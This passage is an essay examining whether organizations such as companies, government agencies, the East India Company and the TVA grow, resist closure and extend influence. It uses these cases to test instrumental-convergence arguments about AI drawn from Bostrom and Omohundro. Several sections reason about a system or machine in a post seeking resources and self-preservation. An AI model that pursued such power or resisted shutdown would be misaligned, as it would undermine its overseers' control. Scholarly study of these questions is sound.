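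### Companies with too much cash

Company managers are similarly tempted to expand their organizations, and have more freedom to do so. Bigger companies tend to pay their executives more, and expansion creates senior jobs for the people below them. Economists call expansion that benefits managers at the owners' expense empire-building.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the American economist Michael Jensen argued that conflict between managers and shareholders over payouts is worst when a company has a lot of free cash flow. This is the money left after the company has paid for every project likely to earn more than its cost of capital. Suppose a company takes in $100 million and has good uses for $60 million. The shareholders would do best to receive the other $40 million. But paying it out leaves the managers with less to control, and the next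 time they need money they may have to ask investors, who will want to know what it is for. The managers therefore have a reason to keep the $40 million and look for acquisitions to spend it on.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies had far more cash than they could spend on good places to drill. They kept spending heavily on exploration and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon went into office equipment. Jensen thought debt was a good remedy, because managers can cut a dividend but have to pay interest.

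A company may be rich because it has good managers with good investments to make, so it is hard to tell from rich companies how cash itself affects what managers do. Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer avoided this problem in *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994) by studying eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits, which gave them cash without improving their investment opportunities. The managers mostly kept the money in the company, and many of the acquisitions they made with it failed. Eleven companies is a tiny sample, but Jarrad Harford's *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (1999) used a much larger one and also found that companies with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to attempt acquisitions, which tended to reduce the company's value.

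Large losses don't always deter managers from acquisitions, because the managers may still gain personally. In a study of American bank mergers, Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen (2001) found that chief executives were usually paid more after an acquisition, even when the share price fell and they lost money on their own shares.

The average acquisition is weaker evidence that managers put growth ahead of profit. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz (2005) calculated that American acquirers' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of deals made from 1998 to 2001, but a few enormous deals accounted for the loss. Bad deals also don't prove that managers want size for its own sake, since overconfident managers overpay too. But the windfall study found that companies bought more when they had spare cash, although nothing else about their prospects had improved. In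 these cases, companies expanded at the expense of profit, the one measure of success their departments share.

### The growth of states

States have grown far more than the average company. In *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000), Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht estimate that government spending in a group of industrial countries rose from about 11 percent of output around 1870 to 28 percent in 1960 and 46 percent in 1996.

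Officials' ambitions can explain at most part of the growth in government spending. Conybeare points out that Niskanen's model explains how much a government spends, but it explains continued growth only if officials also become more powerful. Voters in richer countries may want more schools and hospitals. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991) cites an estimate by the economist Thomas Borcherding that rising public demand accounts for only about half of the growth. The other half may also have causes other than officials' ambitions. Teaching and nursing, for example, become relatively expensive as wages rise, because it is hard to make a teacher or a nurse much more productive. Much of the increase also consists of pensions and benefits, which go to recipients outside the government and leave officials with little to control.

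In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises such as wars and depressions cause governments to expand, and that governments only partly shrink back afterwards, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. By then, new agencies have acquired staff and supporters, people have got used to higher taxes, and courts have approved powers that they would once have rejected. The ratchet effect requires no long-term plan, because at each step people respond to an emergency and then fail to undo everything they did.

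Spending figures only partly support the ratchet. US federal spending was about 10 percent of output in 1940, over 40 percent in 1944 and about 11 percent in 1948, so nearly all of the wartime increase disappeared. The Korean War pushed it up to about 20 percent, and it has never returned to its level of the late 1940s. Higgs was more interested in government powers than in spending, and his case is stronger for powers. In 1943, for example, the government began requiring employers to deduct income tax from wages, and it still does.

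Staff numbers are the best evidence against steady growth. The US federal government employed roughly two million civilians outside the postal service in both the early 1950s and the early 2020s, although the population more than doubled in between. Officials who wanted larger staffs evidently didn't get them. But these figures understate the government's growth, because states and cities carry out many federal programmes and contractors do much of the rest. Johnson and Libecap (1994) note in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* that state and local employment grew much faster than federal employment. Still, growth through other employers' staff differs from what Parkinson described at the Admiralty, where the number of officials itself increased.

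### Is the drive only human?

Most of these explanations rest on what people want, so a critic who attributes organizations' power to their members' wishes can accept them. If organizations grow only because of such wishes, we can learn little from their growth about a system that has no interest in pay, rank or security.

The US Forest Service provides some evidence for the critic's view. In the 1960s most of its professional staff were foresters and engineers, and selling more timber suited both their training and the agency's budget. The agency then began to hire people from other fields. According to Johnson and Libecap, the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, had 121 wildlife biologists in 1972 and 1,159 in 1991, while the number of foresters barely changed. Some employees started to campaign openly against timber sales, and top officials seemed willing to give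 up money, and even their jobs, rather than cut more trees. As its members' goals changed, the agency put less effort into increasing its budget.

A common argument is that officials benefit from expanding their organizations, whatever their private motives. Niskanen argued in 1968 that budget maximization was a reasonable approximation even for officials who cared little about money and mainly wanted to serve the public. For example, the head of a coastguard will ask for more ships whether the aim is to rescue sailors or to gain prestige.

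The critic treats two kinds of reward as one. Higher pay for a bigger fleet motivates only someone who wants higher pay, and the critic is right about that. But more ships also help with the work itself, so any holder of the post who is trying to do the job, whether a person or a machine, has a reason to want them, even without a wish for pay or rank. This is instrumental convergence applied to a job.

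People who change posts provide the most direct evidence that an official's position on spending depends on the post. An examiner under Rufus Miles, an official at the US Bureau of the Budget in the 1940s, severely criticized one agency's spending, then went to work for that agency and was soon defending what he had criticized. Caspar Weinberger earned the nickname "Cap the Knife" for cutting budgets as Richard Nixon's budget director, but later, as Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, he fought for one of the largest peacetime US military build-ups. Both men presumably had much the same private ambitions before and after they moved. These are only anecdotes, though, and Weinberger may have believed all along that defence deserved more and other departments less. The cases also show that a post can reward cuts as easily as growth.

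Dolan's survey suggests that holding a post often does little to make officials want more money for its work. More money for AIDS research would have helped the health officials do their jobs, but they wanted less spent on it than the public did. They may have been thinking as taxpayers, or as parents with children in public schools. A system without human wishes would have neither these competing concerns nor a desire for promotion, so it is unclear whether it would ask for more money than the officials did or less.

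## How organizations resist closure, and how often they fail

An organization has to stay open to do anything else, and self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. A coastguard chief who wants to rescue sailors can't do it if the coastguard closes. The staff have a simpler reason to resist closure, which is to keep their jobs.

People often fight to keep an organization open. They have several methods, some of which work well, but they lose more often than the popular belief that bureaucracies never die would suggest.

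### Finding something else to do

In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, collected small sums from ordinary Americans, and volunteers ran local chapters across the country. The foundation paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955, researchers announced that a huge trial the year before had shown the vaccine to be effective, which left the foundation with much less to do.

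The sociologist David Sills, who was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time, argued in *The Volunteers* (1957) that it was well placed to take up a new purpose, partly because many of its members valued it for more than its work on polio. A year later its leaders announced that it would turn to birth defects, among other things. It is now called the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

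The case is an imperfect example of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to stay switched on if there were no games left to win. The foundation had nearly reached its goal, and its leaders kept it going by changing the goal. But Bostrom's list of instrumental goals also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged. Perhaps the members had come to care about the foundation for its own sake. Or perhaps its real goal had always been something like children's health, in which case it, like the robot, had a reason to keep going while that goal was unmet. It is hard to say which, because members can agree to fight polio without ever settling why.

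Some organizations fail to adapt. The Townsend movement campaigned for generous old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost most of its followers after Social Security began paying pensions. Its remaining clubs held social evenings and sold vitamins. Adapting can also be risky. Among 142 independent US federal agencies, those that adapted on their own initiative were more likely to be closed, though staying the same didn't clearly protect an agency either.

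### Supporters, statutes and the cost of closing

An agency is safer if the people it serves will complain when somebody tries to close it. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, trace this idea to Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who argued in 1950 that agencies try to survive by seeking support from legislators, clients and other interested groups.

The US government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply airships. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) lists it among the bodies that Congress eliminated in 1995, but it lasted much longer. Congress ordered the government to sell off the helium in 1996. By 2013 the airships were long gone, but hospitals, chip makers and physicists relied on the reserve. They warned of shortages if it closed on schedule, so Congress voted to keep it running. The government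 finally sold it in 2024.

A statute also helps an agency survive. A president can usually abolish by order what a president created by order, but an agency established by law keeps its legal basis until Congress changes that law. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, estimated that American agencies with a basis in statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those that began with an executive decision. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organizations from the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression of the 1930s. Those that began with a law lasted an average of 36.9 years, and the others 22.8. This may be partly because Congress passes laws for work it already expects to last. For example, eight of the 63 organizations gave emergency relief, and they lasted only about eight years on average.

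Congress can also protect an agency by giving its leaders fixed terms and writing their qualifications into law, which makes it harder for a new president to appoint someone who wants to weaken the agency. Political scientists call this "hardwiring" and tend to assume that it lasts. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) cites some cases that don't fit this assumption, including the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed in 1985, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which closed in 1995.

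Closing an agency is also expensive, at least at first. The government has to pay severance and move staff, and politicians may have to agree to other spending to win over the agency's supporters. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would have to continue elsewhere. She cited a study of an earlier proposal in which the only saving was $3.5 million, from removing her own office and staff. O'Leary had an interest in keeping the department open, but the record supports her general point. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was large, although politicians nearly always say they are closing an agency to save money.

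People can also campaign against closure. In 2014, the Norwegian government began an effort to merge small local authorities. Many municipalities held referendums, and most of those voted no. The number of municipalities still fell from 428 to 356 by 2020, partly because parliament forced some of them to merge. The northern county of Finnmark held a referendum in 2018, and 87 percent of voters opposed a merger with neighbouring Troms. Most of these voters didn't work for the county, so the resistance came largely from people whose jobs weren't at risk. Parliament merged the two counties anyway, but a later government let them separate again in 2024.

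### Counting dead agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever disappear by comparing the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies in 1923, 27 had disappeared by 1973. That is 15 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year, which seems to support the common opinion. Some later accounts give a different total, such as Lewis's 421, which apparently includes agencies that opened after 1923.

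Kaufman's method misses every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Of the 63 New Deal organizations that Boin and colleagues followed, 54 percent lasted no longer than 12 years, so they opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Kaufman acknowledged that his sample strongly favoured continuity.

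Lewis avoided most of it by tracking agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, to list the agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, research institutes and a few other types. He found 426, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His paper gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The 426 agencies existed for about 6,550 years in total, so roughly 3.8 percent of them ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

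How often agencies end depends on how ending is defined. Lewis didn't count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. He did count it if its name, location and functions all changed, even if the staff carried on with some of the same work. Governments often close agencies but seldom give up the work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the commission's remaining functions. The Council on Economic Policy opened in 1973, and an Economic Policy Board absorbed it a year later.

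Whether the Interstate Commerce Commission failed to survive depends on what counts as survival. This is less clear-cut for an organization than for a person, because an organization has several things to preserve and different people care about each. Its clients want the service to continue, its employees want their jobs, and its leaders may want to keep their independence. A merger can satisfy some of these people and ruin others. An organization without one consistent ranking of outcomes may therefore have no settled view on whether a particular merger counts as death.

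### Who closes agencies, and when

Before the 1994 election, Republicans promised to close three science agencies in the US Department of the Interior. After they won control of Congress, they refused to fund the Bureau of Mines, which shut within three months. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and work moved to the third agency, the Geological Survey, which carried on much as it had since 1879.

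Lewis thinks cases like this are typical, because opponents of a new agency wait for a chance to get rid of it. He estimated that the risk of closure was about 67 percent higher under a president who was not from the party that held the White House when the agency began. The risk more than triples if one party controlled both the White House and Congress when the agency began and the other party later controls both.

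An agency can provoke its own closure by doing its job. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other agencies. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and angered Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. Its economists could have made the bureau safer by forecasting higher prices, but it would then have done its job less well.

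Growth can also endanger an agency, because extending its influence may bring it new enemies as well as useful supporters. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, officially to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

Parties also close organizations they created themselves. Democrats had created all the New Deal organizations, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of those that didn't survive. Many of these bodies dealt with an emergency that was over by the mid-1940s. Party labels can also mislead in Britain. *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), by Oliver James, Nicolai Petrovsky, Alice Moseley and George Boyne, studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, to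 make their mark. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

Carpenter and Lewis also asked how the risk of closure changes with an agency's age. They proposed that politicians can't see directly whether an agency is competent and loyal, so they learn about it mainly from rare events, such as scandals and disasters. Because closure is hard to undo, politicians wait for more evidence before acting. Few agencies should therefore close in their first year. After several years, such events will have exposed many of the bad ones, and the rest will look more trustworthy. The traditional view was instead that a new agency is the most vulnerable and becomes safer every year as it gathers supporters.

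The American data fit this better than the traditional view. The hazard rate is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. It starts low, peaks at about five years and then falls unevenly. The peak isn't sharp, because the estimates for the second and fifth years are too close to tell apart.

The hazard rate can fall as agencies age even if no agency becomes safer, so a falling rate doesn't show that agencies get better at defending themselves. Suppose a government opens 100 agencies, half with a 10 percent chance of closing each year and half with a 1 percent chance. At first, 5.5 percent close each year. After twenty years, about 6 of the fragile agencies and 41 of the sturdy ones are left. The overall rate has fallen to 2.2 percent because most of the fragile agencies have closed, although each survivor faces the same risk as on the day it opened.

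### Companies, congregations and international bodies

Listed companies disappear faster than agencies. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They estimated that half of any group of new companies typically disappears within about ten years. A company's risk of disappearing depended little on its age, though it was somewhat lower in the first few years.

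| Organizations | Source | Ended | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies open in 1923 | Kaufman | 27 of 175 by 1973 | 0.3% |
| US religious congregations | Duke Today | not given | 1% |
| New Deal organizations, 1933–36 | Boin and colleagues | 47 of 63 by 2007 | 2.5% |
| US agencies opened 1946–97 | Lewis | 251 of 426 by 1997 | 3.8% |
| North American listed companies, 1950–2009 | Daepp and colleagues | all but 6,873 of over 25,000 | 5.8% |

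The agency rates are rough averages, calculated by dividing the number of endings by the years the agencies existed. The company rate is an estimate by Daepp and colleagues that allows for companies that still existed in 2009. It implies a half-life of about 12 years, though their other methods give somewhat different results.

"Death" is a misleading word for what happens to many companies, because they are bought or merged rather than shut down. Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when its sales reports stopped appearing in a commercial database. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1 percent of these deaths, while bankruptcy caused 4.5 percent and liquidation 3.5 percent. A company's owners may welcome a takeover if the price is high enough. In April 2022, Twitter's board adopted a "poison pill", a rule that would have made it very expensive for Elon Musk to take over the company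 by buying up its shares. Ten days later, the board accepted his offer, and when he tried to back out in July, it sued to make him complete the purchase.

US companies have become less likely to last long on the stock market. Rene Bakker and Matthew Josefy studied nearly 32,000 listed US companies, as reported in Carrier Management (2018). Companies that went public in the 1960s had a 50 percent chance of lasting twenty years, compared with 20 percent for those that went public in the 1990s.

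Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rates in the US federal government, followed by private companies. Glor had not expected this result, which reverses the order in the table. Comparisons between sectors are unreliable when studies differ in which organizations they include and what they count as an ending.

American churches and synagogues are at the other extreme. About 1 percent of religious congregations close each year, one of the lowest rates that researchers have observed for any kind of organization, according to Duke Today (2008). Mark Chaves, a sociologist who worked on the study, thought the rate was low because congregations have ways of staying alive even when very weak, not because they are healthy. A shrinking church can share a minister with its neighbour, for example, or do without a paid one. Such a church is good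 at surviving but has almost no power. The agencies in Kaufman's sample apparently closed at only a third of the congregations' rate, which is another reason to distrust the sample.

International organizations also have a mixed record of survival. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine dates from 1815 and still operates, but 39 percent of the intergovernmental organizations created since then no longer exist. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, dissolved in 1991. Its rival NATO lost its main opponent but took on new members and missions, much as the polio foundation had taken on birth defects.

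In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organizations were functioning. The rest were either dead or what she called zombies, which still exist but make little progress towards their official aims. Zombies count as successes when organizations are judged by their death rate. Their survival may well benefit the few people they employ, but it doesn't support the argument that organizations pursue power.

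### USAID and the Department of Education

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had nearly everything that is supposed to protect an agency. It dated from 1961, employed more than 10,000 people and had a basis in statute. It stopped operating less than six months into Donald Trump's second term, although Congress hadn't passed a law to abolish it. Trump froze most foreign aid on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. Within weeks, his administration had closed the headquarters to staff and put most of them on leave. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and on July 1 the State Department took over what was left.

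Lewis's work would have put USAID in the group most at risk of closure, since it began under a Democratic president and Congress and closed under a Republican president and Congress. But USAID had survived several earlier years of Republican control of the presidency and Congress, under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term. It was probably vulnerable partly because most of the people who depended on it lived abroad and couldn't vote in American elections, although American farmers and contractors did business with it.

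The Department of Education has lasted longer. Ronald Reagan promised to abolish it in 1980, the year it opened, and Republicans tried again in the 1990s. In March 2025, the department announced it would cut its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200, and Trump ordered his education secretary to prepare to close it as far as the law allowed. The Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead in July while a legal challenge continued. In November, the department announced that other departments would take over running many of its programmes.

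At the end of 2025 the department still existed, because only Congress can repeal the 1979 law that created it. A study like Lewis's would count it as a survivor, even though it had lost half of its jobs, and jobs are what most of the staff would have been fighting to keep.

### Trying to survive and surviving

These death rates don't directly measure how hard organizations resist. An organization can fight and lose, as USAID did, or survive for decades because nobody bothers to close it. Others don't try to survive, like the Atlantic Philanthropies foundation, which closed when its founder had planned. To measure resistance, researchers would have to record what people did when somebody threatened to close their organization, but the studies of death rates mostly record only dates.

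Survivorship bias makes the problem worse, because people judge how long agencies last by the ones that survived. The Geological Survey is well known, but hardly anyone remembers the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board, which no longer exist. Lewis suggests that this is one reason people believe older agencies are so durable.

Some companies can last a very long time by chance alone. If companies have a half-life of ten years whatever their age, about one in a thousand will last a century, or about 24 out of 25,000 that start together. Business writers would look for a special cause of these companies' longevity, but there wouldn't be one. Real companies don't follow the rule exactly, and Daepp and colleagues saw signs that more of them reach a very great age than a constant risk would predict. A few old companies may therefore be sturdier than the rest, but their age alone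 doesn't prove it.

The argument from organizations is that some of them regularly resist shutdown because of how they work, and a list of old organizations isn't enough to show this. The figures for companies give it little support. If organizations steadily turned their resources into protection, their risk of disappearing should fall as they age, but for listed companies it barely does. States may be a better case because very few have disappeared since 1945, though other states contributed a lot to their survival.

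The evidence from agencies is more favourable. Agencies created by statute close about half as often as others, and survivorship bias can't explain the difference because the comparison includes agencies that closed. But Congress passed the statutes, usually before the agencies had any staff, and the protection came from politicians who wanted the work to continue after they lost office. An agency's staff can add to that protection by looking after their clients and their friends in Congress, but it is hard to say how much difference this makes.

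High death rates don't show that organizations accept closure, either. Unions representing USAID's employees sued the government within weeks of the freeze, and former staff protested in Washington. They lost, though they wanted to keep their agency open as much as anyone at the Geological Survey did.

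## How organizations extend their influence

An organization can survive and grow while controlling little beyond its own staff and money. Some also gain control of land, people or decisions that nobody assigned to them. The English East India Company is an extreme case.

### From trading posts to Bengal

On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter that gave them a monopoly of English trade with Asia. For the next century and a half, their East India Company bought spices, cloth and tea. It also ran a few fortified settlements on the Indian coast, mostly with the permission of Indian rulers.

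In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company's council at Madras sent troops under Robert Clive to take it back. Clive recovered Calcutta early the next year. He could have stopped there, but he joined a plot by Bengali bankers and nobles to replace the nawab with one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's 3,100 men faced about 50,000. The plotters commanded much of the larger army and kept their troops out of the fighting, and Clive won with 27 dead.

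Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers huge sums for their help, including £234,000 to Clive. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, which had at least 20 million people. The Company spent the money on cloth, which it had previously bought largely with silver from Britain, and on soldiers, who could conquer more territory to tax. By the 1840s it had about 250,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. In 1833 the politician Thomas Macaulay, quoted in Stern's *The Company-State* (2011), found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders had a larger population, revenue and army than the British government managed directly.

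### What the directors wanted

The Company's shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who met in London and often opposed their employees' wars. Between 1767 and 1769 the council at Madras fought Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore. Its deputies in the field appointed an ally as military governor of Mysore, though they never conquered it. The war went badly, and the council had to make peace.

In March 1770 the directors of the East India Company wrote to Madras that the council there had acted "contrary to our express injunctions" and had given every neighbouring ruler reason to suspect the Company of "encroaching designs". They also objected to a plan by Madras and Bengal to save money for future wars by buying fewer goods for sale in Britain. The Company needed those goods to pay its dividends and the £400,000 a year it now owed the British government.

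Nobody in London had ordered Robert Clive to take over Bengal for the East India Company, but many people there soon relied on the income. When news of the Bengal revenue reached London in 1766, the directors warned that the Company should pay its debts before it raised its dividend. The shareholders voted for a higher dividend anyway, and the government soon demanded its own share. These payments help to explain why the directors' protests had so little effect.

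The directors had no more success in 1843, when Major General Charles Napier seized Sind, in what is now Pakistan. Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests that nobody in the capital had authorized, opens with this case. Before the conquest, Napier wrote in his journal, "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so." The directors condemned him and called for the return of the territory, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful. But the cabinet kept Sind. William Gladstone, a cabinet member, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". In 1844 the directors dismissed the governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, who had backed Napier, but Sind remained British until 1947.

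Anderson explains such cases as a severe form of the principal-agent problem. Local dangers look bigger to an officer on a frontier than to leaders in the capital. Once he has taken territory, the money and lives have already been lost, the public sides with its soldiers, and giving the land back might look weak. Leaders therefore often accept territory they would never have agreed to conquer, unless keeping it risks economic isolation or a war with another strong state.

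Ellenborough defended the conquest of Sind in a letter to Queen Victoria. He wrote that a balance between several states kept the peace in Europe, but that the British had destroyed any balance in India, and "to exist we must continue to be supreme". By this reasoning, each conquest justifies another, because it gives the conqueror a longer frontier to defend and more people who want to remove him.

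### Accident or ambition?

Stern argues that the East India Company acted as a government long before the Battle of Plassey in 1757. He disagrees, at least about the Company, with the historian John Seeley, who wrote in 1883 that the British seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". In a review of Stern's book, Peers (2012) gives examples of the Company acting as a government. It minted its own coins, and its officials at Madras decided who could carry an umbrella. In 1687 it gave the town a mayor and twelve aldermen. By then it was fighting, or about to fight, both Siam and the nawab of Bengal. The directors wrote that year of founding a "sure English dominion in India for all time to come".

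The Company also tried asking for power. In 1715 it sent John Surman to the Mughal court with 160 wagons of presents and supplies. Surman asked for trading privileges, but also for permanent control of the towns around Calcutta and the right to punish Mughal subjects who committed crimes there. The emperor issued a grant in 1717, and the directors gave Surman a bonus of £5,000.

Stern's evidence shows that the Company's leaders wanted to govern, but mostly in and around the places where they traded. They lost their war of the 1680s and had to apologize to the emperor Aurangzeb and pay a fine. History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* points out that Europeans would have left little trace in Asia if they had all been expelled as late as 1750. It is hard to see a plan for ruling India in this record. But "absence of mind" is also wrong, because Clive and Napier knew exactly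 what they were doing, and at each stage somebody intended the next conquest.

### Would a more obedient Company have conquered less?

In the 1680s the East India Company had a single point of decision, with its directors and their men in India fighting the same war, and it lost. In 1757 Clive acted without orders from London and won. The main difference was probably the Mughal empire, which was strong under Aurangzeb and falling apart by Clive's time.

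Parliament later tried to centralize the Company's decision-making. The Company ran short of money in 1772 and asked the government for a loan. An act of 1773 gave a governor-general in Bengal authority over the wars of the Company's other Indian governments. An act of 1784 created a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the directors. It also declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". According to *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940), shareholders also could no longer veto a proposal that the directors and the board had agreed on.

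The lines of command were much clearer after 1784, but the East India Company conquered far more of India than it had before. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, took so much land at such expense that London replaced him in 1805, though it kept most of the land.

Anderson's figures suggest why tighter control may not mean less conquest. He classified 251 territorial expansions by great powers since 1816 and found that local agents had carried out 55 of them without authorization, including the conquests of Sind and the Punjab by the Company's armies. Agents acted without authorization in 45 of the 120 expansions where the territory had no telegraph station, but in only 10 of the 131 where it had one. Anderson still finds this difference after controlling for the date and the distance from the capital.

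The telegraph apparently made it harder for officers to conquer territory on their own initiative. But governments themselves ordered 121 expansions into places that had a telegraph. Anderson couldn't count failed attempts, and his figures don't show whether better communications reduced conquest overall.

The effect of more unity on the East India Company's expansion would have depended on whose aims won. If its officers had obeyed the directors, it would probably have taken less of India, because the directors usually cared more about dividends than land. If the directors had shared Wellesley's aims, it might have taken the same territory sooner.

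The East India Company kept ruling territory in India after its original purpose, trade, had ended. It lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped trading altogether after 1833. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the British Crown took over its territories the following year. The Company continued to exist legally until 1874.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority takes on partners

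Most organizations can't use force, so they have to gain influence among people who can refuse. One way to do this is to give those people a share in decisions. The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, make fertilizer and sell electricity in one of the poorest parts of the country. Private electricity companies fought it in court, and many residents had reason to distrust a federal agency that was about to flood their farms.

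The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949, one of his two most cited works according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021). He found that the TVA gave most of its work with farmers, and the money for it, to the state agricultural colleges instead of building up its own staff. The colleges already had agents in almost every county and close ties with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers.

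Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to protect it from threats. He distinguished a real share of power, which an organization gives to groups strong enough to harm it, from a formal role, which makes people feel involved but doesn't change who makes the decisions. The colleges got real power, while the local farmers' associations that helped run the fertilizer programme mostly got formal roles.

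In return, the colleges and their allies defended the TVA in the valley and in Congress, and they also changed what it did. The TVA first planned to buy a wide strip of land around its reservoirs and keep it for public use. Its agricultural staff, who were close to the colleges, objected to taking so much farmland, and the TVA bought less. The fertilizer programme mainly reached landowning farmers rather than tenants, and the Black agricultural colleges had almost no part in it.

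The TVA even sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies, including the Soil Conservation Service, which the colleges saw as a rival, and the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers. Many of the TVA's founders had hoped to help these farmers.

The partnership was deliberate. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and wanted to work through the colleges from the start. But probably no one at the TVA set out to oppose the rest of the New Deal. Selznick thought the TVA's official talk of "grass-roots" democracy made it easier to overlook how much the agency had given up.

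The TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, quarrelled with a fellow director, David Lilienthal, over how to deal with the private electricity companies. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes disputes serious enough to endanger the project. Roosevelt dismissed Arthur Morgan in 1938. The next year the TVA bought out the main private electricity company in Tennessee, and it eventually became the largest electric utility in the United States. The more united board may have helped, but the Supreme Court had also just thrown out a lawsuit by the companies.

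Selznick's account suggests that a more unified TVA would have stayed closer to its purpose but had less local influence. Because the directors had divided the work between them, Harcourt Morgan could run agriculture largely as he liked and give the colleges what they wanted. A board with one firm policy might have kept the land around the reservoirs and done more for tenants, but it would have made enemies of the colleges while the agency's survival was still in doubt.

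Other historians have put less weight on co-optation. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, emphasizes "ruthless domination" and conflict between New Deal factions. If that is right, some of what Selznick saw as concessions to win local support may have been one faction defeating another.

The local support didn't last, either. Hargrove's *Prisoners of Myth* dates the agency's time of troubles from 1970. The American Heritage article *What has befallen "the greatest peacetime achievement of twentieth-century America"* describes a revolt across the region by farmers, electricity customers, unions and people whose land had been strip-mined. The TVA had won over the groups that mattered in the 1930s, but it had since become a huge power company, and its actions now angered a different set of people.

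### Agencies that politicians find hard to refuse

The county agents who helped reshape the TVA owed much of their influence to an earlier expansion by the US Department of Agriculture. In 1904 the department sent Seaman Knapp to show Texas farmers how to grow cotton despite the boll weevil, an insect that was ruining their crops. Local merchants and bankers helped pay for the work, and it spread across the South. In 1914 Congress permanently funded county agents throughout the country.

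In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians go along with what its officials want even though the politicians would have preferred something else. To achieve this, the officials need aims of their own, the ability to carry them out, and a good reputation among many different groups, so that no one party or industry can control them.

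The Post Office gained this kind of freedom partly by bringing mail to farms. Congress first provided money for rural delivery in 1893, but the head of the Post Office thought the service would cost too much and refused to spend the money. His successor began a trial in 1896, and by 1905 there were more than 30,000 rural routes. These made thousands of small post offices unnecessary. Congressmen had used jobs in those offices to reward their supporters, but farmers liked rural delivery so much that Congress accepted the loss. The Post Office later offered savings accounts, which bankers had opposed, and delivered parcels, which private delivery companies had tried to prevent.

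Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, fed borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "poison squad", to see whether they fell ill. He also recruited women's clubs, doctors, state chemists and some food manufacturers to his campaign for a national food law. Congress passed one in 1906 and put his bureau in charge of testing. In 1905, the department's chief forester, Gifford Pinchot, had persuaded Congress to move the national forests into his department from the Department of the Interior.

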